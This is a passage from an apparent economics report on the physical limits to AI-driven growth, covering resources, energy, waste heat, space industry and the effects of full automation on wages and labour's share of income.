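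But industry doesn't need nearly that much gold. Electronics uses less than a tenth of the gold sold each year, and people already own over 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bars. Silver is harder to do without, because electronics and today's solar panels use a lot of it, but copper conducts electricity almost as well. In Binder's model, growth would still be 64% if mines for iron, gold, silver and similar ores needed 20 times as much equipment. That calculation covers higher mining costs, but not the possibility that a metal becomes unavailable.

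All these estimates stop at ten times today's economy. If output doubled every year, it would pass that size in less than three and a half years.

### Oil, electricity and materials for solar power

Oil would run short sooner than most metals. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that doubling the world's capital would use 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and a fivefold increase would use 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. Natural gas could support an economy about eight times as large. Coal could support a much larger one, and factories can turn it into liquid fuel, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

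Binder therefore calculates how fast an economy could grow if it ran entirely on electricity from one source, at the costs projected for 2030. The calculation leaves out construction delays and consumption.

| Source of energy | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present mix, mostly fossil fuels | 79% | 11 months |
| Present mix, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 58% | 14 months |
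| Solar without storage | 68% | 12 months |
| Wind | 65% | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 50% | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 45% | 18 months |

Solar power without storage stops at night, so the last row, which includes four hours of storage, is more realistic than the third. Even the last row is too optimistic, because four hours of storage will not last until morning. Binder agreed when a reader pointed this out. Adding more batteries would slow growth further. His thin solar film, with an energy payback time of days, would remove most of this slowdown if it worked.

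The film system also needs large amounts of certain materials. Binder calculates these amounts for four levels of power, from 18 terawatts (TW, trillion watts), about what the world uses now, to 6,000 TW, which would mean covering all the world's land. The amounts below are in millions of tonnes. The last column is reserves (deposits that miners could profitably work today) divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

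| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 or less | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

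Binder writes that caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 TW, but his own figures imply a limit of 60 to 70 TW, less than two doublings from today. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is a harder problem, but it goes only into the light-absorbing layer, and Binder expects that designs without it are possible. Other perovskites use organic molecules in its place, but they tend to be less stable.

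He also expects copper to run short only after solar panels cover most of the land. The copper resources listed with his solar figures, 1.5 billion tonnes, would be enough for only about 1,700 TW of solar power, with panels covering 28% of the land. He is right only if miners can also use undiscovered deposits, and then almost no copper would be left for other uses.

The system is meant to last one year, so recycling is essential. While the economy is doubling every few weeks, worn-out panels are a tiny fraction of the total. But once growth stops, machines would have to replace the whole system every year. If they lost even 10% of the copper each time, a 6,000 TW system would need over 500 million tonnes of new copper a year, more than 20 times what the world mines now.

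People would also object to covering all the land with solar panels long before the metal for them ran out. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) uses estimates that allow for other uses of land and puts the limit for all renewable energy at about 23 to 114 TW. The top of that range is about six times present energy use, while 6,000 TW is about 300 times. Much of the gap depends on how much land people would give up.

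### How waste heat would warm the planet

Fusion reactors could supply more energy without covering the land, but the heat from using that energy would still be a limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A motor heats its bearings and the air around it, and a computer turns almost all its electricity into heat. The planet can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. Growth in energy use would therefore warm the Earth even if nobody emitted carbon dioxide. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that at the growth rates of his day, heat from human energy use would rival sunlight in less than 200 years.

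Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming from the balance between incoming and outgoing energy. A warm surface radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the warming is

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q/(0.7 × S))^(1/4) − 1]

where T is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15°C. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and 0.7 is the fraction that the Earth absorbs. Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, now about 0.04 watts. Greenhouse gases from human activity add about 2.7 watts, nearly 70 times as much.

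At 1,000 times present energy use, Q is 40 watts. The term 4Q/(0.7 × S) is then 0.168, and the temperature rises by about 4%, or 11°C. Hein and Rudelle use a simpler rule, multiplying 114°C by the ratio of waste heat to incoming sunlight. The table compares the two methods and shows how soon energy use would reach each level.

| Energy use compared with today | Warming, Balbi and Lingam's equation | Warming, Hein and Rudelle's rule | Time to reach it at 2.3% growth | Time if energy use doubles every year |
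|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.1°C | 0.1°C | 100 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 times | 1.2°C | 1.3°C | 200 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 11°C | 13°C | 300 years | 10 years |

*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) gives a third calculation, with warming of 7°C at about 600 times present energy use and 12°C at about 1,100 times. The three calculations agree closely because they all use the same simple physics.

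The real warming would probably be greater, because the equations leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and as ice melts, the surface reflects less sunlight. At 100 times present energy use, waste heat adds 4 watts per square metre, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. With these feedbacks, climate scientists expect a doubling to cause about 3°C of warming in the long run. Oceans would delay part of the warming, but an economy that doubled every year could add heat much faster than greenhouse gases do now.

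*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets its limit at the point where waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C. By Balbi and Lingam's equation, that would happen at about 11,000 times present energy use, but growth would have to stop long before then. Hein and Rudelle set the limit at 7°C of warming, at which parts of the world would become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors for long. If greenhouse gases cause 2°C of that, waste heat can add only 5°C, which would allow energy use to rise about 400-fold, or a little under nine doublings.

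Solar power adds less heat than fusion because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. Hein and Rudelle count its extra heat as zero, but Balbi and Lingam point out that panels are darker than much of the ground they cover. If the ground reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels reflect 10%, the planet keeps an extra 20 units of heat from every 100 units of sunlight. Panels that are 25% efficient turn those 100 units into 25 units of electricity, so each unit of electricity comes with 0.8 units of extra heat. A fusion plant might release two or three units of heat for each unit of electricity, including the heat from using that electricity. Over dark forest or water, solar panels would add almost no heat.

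Reflecting more sunlight into space could offset the warming. But at 1,000 times present energy use, people would have to reflect about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, for as long as they used that much energy. Moving industry off the Earth would avoid the problem.

### Murphy's argument that growth must end

In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Murphy argues that these physical limits will eventually stop economic growth too. Energy use has grown by 2–3% a year for about a century. At 2.3% a year, it would rise tenfold every century and exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in just over 400 years. Murphy uses this calculation to show that energy growth has to stop, not as a forecast. He thinks energy use could more realistically peak within decades as fossil fuels decline.

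The usual reply is that economic value can grow without more energy. A better song or medicine may take no more energy to produce than a worse one. The energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1% a year, so output has grown by 3% a year while energy use has grown by 2%. Economists call this *decoupling*.

Murphy answers that part of the decline comes from more efficient machines, which are approaching their limits. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of the energy they use into motion, and LED lamps could become at most about three times as efficient. Once machines reach those limits, growth would have to come almost entirely from activities that need few physical resources, such as counselling or trading art.

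Murphy then imagines an economy in which physical goods account for half of all spending when their production stops growing. If the economy continues to grow by 2.3% a year, physical goods account for 5% of it after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would cost people almost nothing. Murphy finds this absurd, because everyone needs these goods and their supply is limited, so one person could afford to buy them all and then raise the price. He concludes that their share of spending must eventually stop falling, and that the whole economy would then stop growing. If the share never fell below 25%, for example, the economy could only double after physical growth ended.

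This argument applies the strict land bottleneck to what people buy, and it depends on people continuing to want more physical goods as they get richer. They may not. For example, people in rich countries spend a much smaller share of their income on food than their ancestors did, because there is only so much they want to eat. If a fixed supply of energy and materials were large enough to meet everyone's needs many times over, the last units would go to unimportant uses and could stay cheap. One buyer could not easily corner the market, because the remaining owners would raise their prices as soon as they noticed.

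But meeting new wants may take energy too. Air travel uses a lot of it, and so does AI, which would provide many of the services that are supposed to replace physical goods. If people kept finding uses like these, energy would stay expensive and Murphy's conclusion could hold. He makes a strong case that energy use on Earth must stop growing, but a much weaker case that GDP must stop growing too.

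Hein and Rudelle assume that GDP will keep growing faster than energy use, as it has in the past. Between 1960 and 2015, world GDP rose in proportion to energy use to the power 1.48, so a tenfold increase in energy use would correspond to about a 30-fold increase in GDP. If this relationship continued, renewable energy alone could support a GDP between 1.3 and 14 times its 2017 level. With unlimited fusion power and 5°C of warming from waste heat, GDP could reach about 7,000 times that level. This would take about 450 years at 2% annual growth, or 13 years if the economy doubled every year.

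An industrial explosion might not follow that pattern, because over those decades rich economies were shifting towards services, which need little energy. Binder's fastest-growing economy instead shifts towards metals, machinery and construction, and once it has the right mix, its energy use grows as fast as its output. Efficiency gains are limited, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that the laws of physics allow. Eliminating all of that waste would let those industries double their output only once without using more energy.

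## Expansion into space

Land is fixed only as long as industry stays on Earth. Using sunlight and rock from elsewhere in the solar system would add to it. If land, N, grows along with capital, the long-run growth rate of Y = A × K^a × N^(1−a) becomes

g(Y) = g(A)/(1 − a) + g(N)

The first term is the growth that technical progress supports when land is fixed. The second term means that each percentage point of growth in land eventually adds a full percentage point to the growth of output, even if land earns only 5% of income. Doubling machines and land together doubles output, whether or not machines can replace land. If the energy and materials available to industry doubled every year, and machines could multiply that fast, output could also keep doubling every year without new technology.

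### Room for growth in energy use

Energy use could double only 12 or 13 times before it matched all the sunlight reaching Earth. The Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, is about 2 billion times larger, enough for another 31 doublings.

| Stage | Doublings | Time if energy use doubles every year | Time if it doubles every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From present use to all sunlight reaching Earth | 12–13 | 12–13 years | 300–325 years |
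| From there to the Sun's whole output | 31 | 31 years | 775 years |
| Total | 43–44 | about 44 years | about 1,100 years |

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) cites a similar calculation by Murphy, in which energy use growing by 2.3% a year reaches the Sun's total output within 1,350 years.

Waste heat would stop growth on Earth after energy use had doubled about nine times. At one doubling every 25 years, that would take more than two centuries, so forecasts for this century don't need to include expansion into space if growth stays near its present rate. If energy use doubled every year, industry would have to start moving off Earth within a decade.

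### Launch costs and data centres in orbit

Computing may be the first large industry in orbit, because its output can be sent to Earth by radio. Some orbits are in almost constant sunlight, and a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). But launch costs are about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would cost as much as off-grid solar power on Earth if launch costs fell to about $250 per kilogram, and that electricity in orbit would be cheaper than any present source on Earth if they fell to about $50.

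A whole data centre would cost about the same in either location at $100 per kilogram. The table gives the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years.

| Location | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Earth, off the grid | 36.8–42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 | 30.3 |

The computers cost $25.6 billion whether they are in orbit or on Earth, so even very cheap launches would save only about a fifth compared with a grid-connected site. The comparison may also favour orbit too much, because it writes off the computers after five years in both places, although those on Earth might stay useful for longer. Nobody can replace failed chips in orbit, and Forethought's figure for the resulting loss, 9% of computing power a year, is a guess. Cooling is less of a problem than many people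 assume, since lightweight radiators would make up only 2–5% of the total cost.

Launch prices depend mainly on SpaceX's Starship rocket. By early 2026 it had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had caught and reflown the lower stage but not the upper one. Forethought estimates a price of about $228 per kilogram if SpaceX can reuse only the lower stage, $93 if it can use both stages ten times, and $51 if it can use them 25 times. Propellant and ground operations set a floor of about $13.

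On 25 November 2026, the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data-centre satellites (AFP, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). Each would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres above Earth (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). The first have to be in orbit by 2033 (Aviation Week, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*, 2026) and all of them by 2040 (Inquisitr, *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites*, 2026). Nvidia has announced a computing platform for these satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026), and Google has booked a rocket for a rival project (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026).

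So far these are mostly plans. Forethought expects orbital data centres to remain a negligible share of computing until 2030 but thinks they could house much of the new capacity later in the decade. In its slower scenario, 1,095 Starship launches put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit in 2031.

At that rate, adding as much power in orbit as the world uses now would take about 5 million launches. Each launch burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, so together they would burn more than all the world's gas fields produce in a year. Lighter satellites would reduce these figures, but each doubling would still need twice as many launches as the one before. Growth over dozens of doublings therefore has to use material already in space.

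### Self-reproducing factories on the Moon

Von Neumann described a machine that could copy itself in a "sea" of spare parts. It would follow instructions on a tape to pick out and assemble the parts it needed, then copy the tape for the new machine. This machine finds its parts ready-made, but an industry on the Moon would have to make them out of rock. In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) call this the problem of *closure*, or whether a system can supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs.

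Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a 1980 NASA summer study that proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would mine the soil and pave the ground with slabs of melted rock. Chemical plants would extract the elements, and other machines would make them into parts and use the parts to expand the factory. Freitas and Merkle add that the seed would need 1.7 megawatts of power and could double every year, growing a thousandfold in ten years.

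The one-year doubling time is an assumption, chosen, like the 100 tonnes, partly because similar figures had appeared in earlier work. Energy would not rule it out. Running at 1.7 megawatts for a year gives about 540 megajoules for each kilogram of new factory, roughly ten times the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. It is much harder to show that the factory could make all its own parts. The design allows 7 tonnes for making computer chips, but a single ASML EUV machine for advanced chips weighs more than the entire seed. Older kinds of chip need simpler equipment, but they might not be able to run the AI that replaces human workers.

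*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with a shipment to the Moon of 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and other equipment, including three robots that people operate from Earth. These would make a second generation of machines out of crude alloys, 2.5 times as heavy as the originals. Later generations would improve, with more of their electronics made on the Moon, until the sixth needed nothing from Earth.

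The process takes about 20 years. If the machines work at half speed, Earth sends only 12 tonnes, and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. At full speed, Earth sends 41 tonnes, and the result is up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues then assume that the industry triples every year, which means doubling every seven and a half months. Its energy use would overtake that of the United States after 11 years and be about a million times larger 12 years later.

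Complete closure, where lunar industry makes everything it needs, matters because imports from Earth would otherwise grow as fast as the industry. If the industry started with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and tripled it every year, it would add nearly 1.6 billion tonnes in the tenth year. Importing just 1% of that would mean shipping about 16 million tonnes from Earth that year.

Metzger and colleagues call their assessment "very rough", and it depends heavily on some of the inputs. They assume that printers make 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, but printers on sale at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, each generation could take ten years instead of two. If the machines have sunlight for 40% of the time instead of 70%, the final industry is less than a tenth as large. The paper also leaves out the cost of developing the equipment and operating it from Earth.

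Launching the equipment would be cheap by comparison. Landing one kilogram on the Moon requires about four in low Earth orbit, so at $1,500 per kilogram, launching enough mass into orbit to land the 12 tonnes would cost about $72 million. It's harder to know whether so little equipment can contain a complete industry. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock even on Earth, where repairs and deliveries are much easier. But an economy that had already automated its industry on Earth wouldn't have to start so small. At $100 per kilogram, it could launch enough to land a million tonnes on the Moon for $400 billion, which it could easily afford after a few doublings of output.

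### Collecting the Sun's output

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, consider how to capture most of the Sun's energy with a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate solar collectors in orbit around it. The planet Mercury would supply the material. Their calculation makes five assumptions:

- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as useful power.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
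- A tenth of the power goes into lifting material off the planet.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury is suitable material.

The new collectors send power back to Mercury, where it is used to lift more material. On these assumptions, machines take the whole planet apart in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

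At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts. About 300 of those watts go into lifting material, enough to raise roughly 1,000 kilograms a year. Half of that becomes new collectors at about 4 kilograms per square metre, so each square metre supplies material for about 130 more every year. At that rate, the swarm doubles every seven or eight months despite the five-year delay.

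The calculation is less useful for estimating how fast an economy could grow, because it counts only solar collectors as capital. It assumes that mines, refineries and robots are available whenever there is energy to run them. Binder's estimates for Earth suggest that building these would take longer than building the energy supply.

Heat is another problem. The blogger thequantummilkman criticizes the plan in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and Armstrong and Sandberg themselves wonder how to cool the planet's core. Near the end, the project would use about 10^24 watts. If just 1% of that became heat at Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 6,700°C to radiate it away, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. So the work would have to go much more slowly or happen mostly far from the planet.

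Lighter collectors would avoid most of this difficulty. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. Enough iron film to surround the Sun would use only 0.1% of Mercury's mass, not counting the struts. Capturing most of the Sun's output therefore looks more plausible than taking a planet apart in 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg do not predict when either might begin, but they expect the necessary AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia.

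### The limit set by distance

Once industry used all the Sun's energy, further growth in energy use would require other stars. If energy use doubled every year, the economy would need the output of 100 billion stars within 37 years, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

Suppose that ships spread out in all directions at a fixed speed v, and that stars are evenly spaced. After t years, the ships have reached a sphere of radius vt, so the resources R within reach are proportional to its volume:

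R = c × (vt)³

where c is a constant. The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the total, 3cv³t²/(cv³t³), which simplifies to

g(R) = 3/t

| Years since expansion began | Growth in resources per year | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 100 | 3% | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 years |

Faster ships reach more stars, but speed cancels out of the formula for the percentage growth rate, which after a century is 3% whether ships travel at 1% or 99% of the speed of light. In practice, growth would be slower. The first row means little, because only about a dozen stars lie within ten light years, and settlers would need decades to build an industry around each one. The galaxy is also a fairly flat disc, so after ships reached its upper and lower edges, resources would grow only with the square of time, which gives a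 growth rate of 2/t.

The Sun could supply enough energy for the journeys. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of its output could send probes to every galaxy within reach if each probe carried a 30-gram self-copying machine. Sending 500-tonne machines would take up to 11,400 years of output. Because the universe is expanding, even probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach only about 4 billion galaxies, so the resources within reach are finite however long people wait.

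A fast-growing economy would have little financial reason to send probes to other stars. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take over eight years to reach the nearest star, and its first message would take another four years to return. If consumption doubled every year and the interest rate were 72%, compounded continuously, information worth $1 million when it arrived would be worth about $100 at launch. At 5% interest, it would be worth about $530,000. Investors would therefore have more reason to fund probes after growth had slowed and interest rates had fallen.

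### Whether present growth can last 10,000 years

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, argues that even today's growth rate cannot last another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as the whole world's today. At 100% a year, the economy would reach that size in less than 250 years. Karnofsky concludes that the present era is very unusual, and that growth must eventually slow down, speed up until it meets a limit, or end in collapse.

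Hanson, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, similarly calculates that if output doubled every 15 years for 3,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of one person at today's standard of living.

Critics object that economic value doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of atoms or energy use, because there are vastly more ways to arrange atoms than there are atoms. GDP also adds up yearly improvements at each year's prices, so an economy that had grown by a factor of 3 × 10^70 would not be equivalent to that many copies of today's economy.

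The objection works against a limit based on atoms alone, but people or machines still have to process information to enjoy anything. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculate that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power at the pace of Moore's law for more than 600 years, even if it expanded at the speed of light. That is 300 to 400 doublings, depending on whether each takes two years or 18 months. If value rose in proportion to computing, an economy growing by 2% a year would reach that limit in about 10,000 to 14,000 years. GDP could grow for longer only if each calculation kept becoming more valuable. Nobody has shown this is impossible, so Karnofsky's argument is much stronger for physical output than for GDP.

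### Claims to space resources

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan nevertheless have laws that let companies own the resources they extract, much as a fishing crew owns its catch without owning the sea. The distinction between owning resources and owning territory works for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but it is much less clear how it applies to a company that uses up an entire asteroid or whose solar collectors shade everyone else's.

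A first-use rule, which gives resources to whoever reaches them first, would favor countries that start early. If two countries' space industries triple every year and one starts five years before the other, the earlier one's industry will be 243 times as large for as long as both keep growing at that rate. Under a first-use rule, that country would end up with more than 99% of the resources. Metzger and colleagues warn of a "perpetual lead" for this reason. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends designing a legal framework for property claims before the resources become valuable.

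Other countries would have some bargaining power at first. A young lunar industry would consist of a few tonnes of machines that depended on chips and operators from Earth, and rivals could threaten to attack it or cut off its supplies. Access to cheap launches could also be a source of power. Forethought regards Starship as the only near-term route to large-scale computing in orbit, and SpaceX, which makes Starship, now owns a leading AI developer.

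### Whether distant output belongs in GWP

National accounts generally assign production to the country where the producer is based, so a satellite run by an American company adds to US GDP and to GWP. The output of a lunar factory would count in the same way, and any machines the factory built for its own use would count as investment.

Those machines would be hard to value. A steel beam on the Moon is worth little to anyone on Earth unless lunar industry eventually supplies something people want, such as computing, power beamed from orbit or places to live. If industry in space only made more machines, its physical output could double every year while GWP, measured at market prices, barely rose.

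Output around other stars would be even harder to include, because trade would take years or centuries and prices there would have little connection to prices on Earth. But it could still be counted without trade. Maddison's world totals for AD 1 include the Americas, which had no trade with Europe or Asia, because he valued everything at a common set of prices. Which measure to use depends on the question. Distant factories that send nothing back would not make people on Earth richer, but they would matter to a rival state that feared what they could build.

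## Wages, profits and rents

Full automation could make workers better off and still leave them with almost none of the world's income. If output doubled every year while total wages rose by 10% a year and the number of workers stayed the same, the average worker would earn 10% more each year, but the share of output paid as wages would fall by 45% a year.

| Year | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
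|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 1 | 200 | 66 | 33% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 97 | 3% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 156 | 0.15% |

After ten years each worker earns 2.6 times as much as at the start, but the owners of machines and land receive more than 99.8% of all income. A fall in labour's share of income towards zero therefore doesn't determine what happens to wages. Trammell and Korinek expect the share to fall that far in almost every kind of full automation they review, but find that wages could rise, stagnate or fall.

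### How machines change what workers earn

In the simplest model of full automation, Y = AK + BL, machines are perfect substitutes for workers. One more worker adds B to output however many machines there are, so wages rise only if workers themselves become more productive.

Machines may instead be good but imperfect substitutes for people, so that human work still makes them slightly more useful. If the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is finite but above one, and only machines improve, the growth rate of wages equals that of output divided by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, a thousandfold rise in output raises wages 32-fold and cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 1.9%. With an elasticity of 5, wages rise only fourfold and the share falls to 0.24%.

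Trammell and Korinek compare robots with immigrants. If newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages are unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for them. Newcomers with different skills raise the total wages of existing workers, although people in the jobs that the newcomers do best may end up worse off.

Robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment that people use. Suppose owners can put their capital either into factories that need no people or into equipment for workers. If the factories become twice as productive, owners move capital into them until the remaining equipment earns twice as much as before. With a capital exponent of 0.3, each worker ends up with 63% less equipment and earns 26% less, even though total output rises. Wages would fall unless workers' own productivity grew at least 0.43 times as fast as the robots'.

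Machines compete with people for land too, since a field that grows food could hold solar panels. If land keeps 5% of income, machines are perfect substitutes for people, and only machines improve, then wages fall as machines multiply, because each worker, human or robot, has less land. But the fall is slow, and a thousandfold rise in output lowers wages by about 30%. If machines are imperfect substitutes, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20, which is one divided by land's share. With a land share of 20%, the elasticity would have to be below 5.

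Those wages are measured in goods in general, but they fall in all of these cases when measured in land, because rents rise in proportion to output. With an elasticity of 2 and a land share of 5%, a thousandfold rise in output raises wages 26-fold but rents 1,000-fold, so a year's pay rents only 2.6% as much land as before. Taller buildings and indoor farms could reduce the amount of land people need, and homeowners would be protected from rising rents. Tenants might find housing harder to afford while almost everything else became cheap.

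### Wages before automation is complete

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the years before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over harder and harder tasks as technology improves. Wages depend on a race between automation, which makes people easier to replace, and investment, which supplies machines that make the remaining human work more valuable.

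Wages can collapse before automation is complete. At the start of the simulations, the economy has 4.6 units of capital per worker, and machines do 61% of tasks. If machines became able to do 82% of tasks with no extra investment, each automated task would get 5.6 units of capital and each human task 5.6 units of labour, so people would be no scarcer than machines. With any more automation, some people would have to compete with machines for the same tasks and accept the same pay. At the model's starting values, the wage would fall from 1.4 units of output to 0.5.

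| Scenario | Speed of automation | Growth of output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining human tasks a year | About 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline | All tasks within 20 years | Reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive | All tasks within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | Slows after the burst | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

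If some human tasks always remain, wages can keep rising even with quite fast automation. In this model, wages grow about twice as fast as human tasks disappear, up to a peak of 18% a year when 9% of the remaining tasks disappear each year. Faster automation reduces wage growth, and if more than 18% of the remaining tasks disappear each year, wages eventually collapse. Jones and Tonetti estimate that human tasks disappeared at 1.7% a year in the past, far below either threshold.

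A government could raise wages by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, a planner who cared only about wages would start doing so in year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose nearly everything it could have produced.

A fixed resource such as land makes the outlook for wages worse. If it earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. But that simulation leaves out general technical progress. When Korinek and Suh let machines speed up research, better technology raises the productivity of both people and machines, and wages soar. They do not combine the two cases, so their model can't show which effect would be stronger.

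The size of the collapse in wages is also uncertain, because it follows from an assumption that one worker does as much as one unit of capital in any task a machine can do. Trammell and Korinek point out that past data fit equally well with models in which people earn much more, or much less, after full automation. The case for expecting wages to fall at some point is stronger than the case for any estimate of how far they would fall.

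Average wages also hide differences between workers. If people differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group of the most capable workers earns more and more, while workers who can do nothing that machines can't earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

### When pay depends on the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. In its model, AI can do any job given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Machines eventually take on every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and moving goods, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some less essential work, such as crafts or hospitality, may still be done only by people.

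A worker then earns the value of the computing needed to do the same job. If replacing an engineer takes twice as much computing as replacing a clerk, the engineer earns twice as much. Nobody can earn more than this for long, because firms would buy the computing instead. People whose work has not been automated earn less than this, since firms would otherwise have automated it.

Restrepo concludes that wages would on average be higher than before such AI existed, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. The disagreement comes largely from the starting point. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, note that the gain applies to a move from no automation to complete automation, and that workers might not gain if the move starts from today's partial automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 0.5 with no automation, 1.4 at today's level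 and 0.5 again once machines do everything, so workers end up no worse off than they would be without machines but earn about a third of what they earn now.

Cheap computing could also make the guarantee worth little. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that robots and computing could do a worker's job for roughly 8% of the present wage. Under Restrepo's rule, competition would push pay down to about that level. Goods would also become cheaper, so living standards would fall by less than 92%, but people with no income besides wages could still be much poorer.

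In this model, labour's share can be no larger than the computing needed to replace all workers, divided by the sum of that amount and all existing computing. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, and that this stock doubles about every ten months. Matching 4 billion workers would require 400 times as many chips, which would take about seven years at that pace. Labour's share could then be at most 50%, falling to at most 0.25% after another seven years.

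Physical work might take longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* notes that perception and movement, which people find easy, can require enormous amounts of computing. If some essential physical tasks need enough computing, people could keep doing them for a long time and labour could keep a substantial share of income. Labour's share would stay high permanently only if computing stopped growing or some tasks proved impossible to automate.

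*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different limit, the cost of having people check what AI systems produce. Without enough checking, more AI work could yield output that looks useful but isn't. Human checkers would therefore remain valuable, but only until machines can check output reliably, which Restrepo assumes will eventually happen.

### Pay for work that people prefer people to do

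A preference for human workers could support wages even if machines could do every job. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages keep growing because people remain scarce.

Total wages could rise even if only a very small share of spending goes to human work. If output rises 1,000-fold while spending on human work falls from 60% of income to 1%, total wages still rise 17-fold. But if the share falls to 0.01%, total wages drop by more than 80%.

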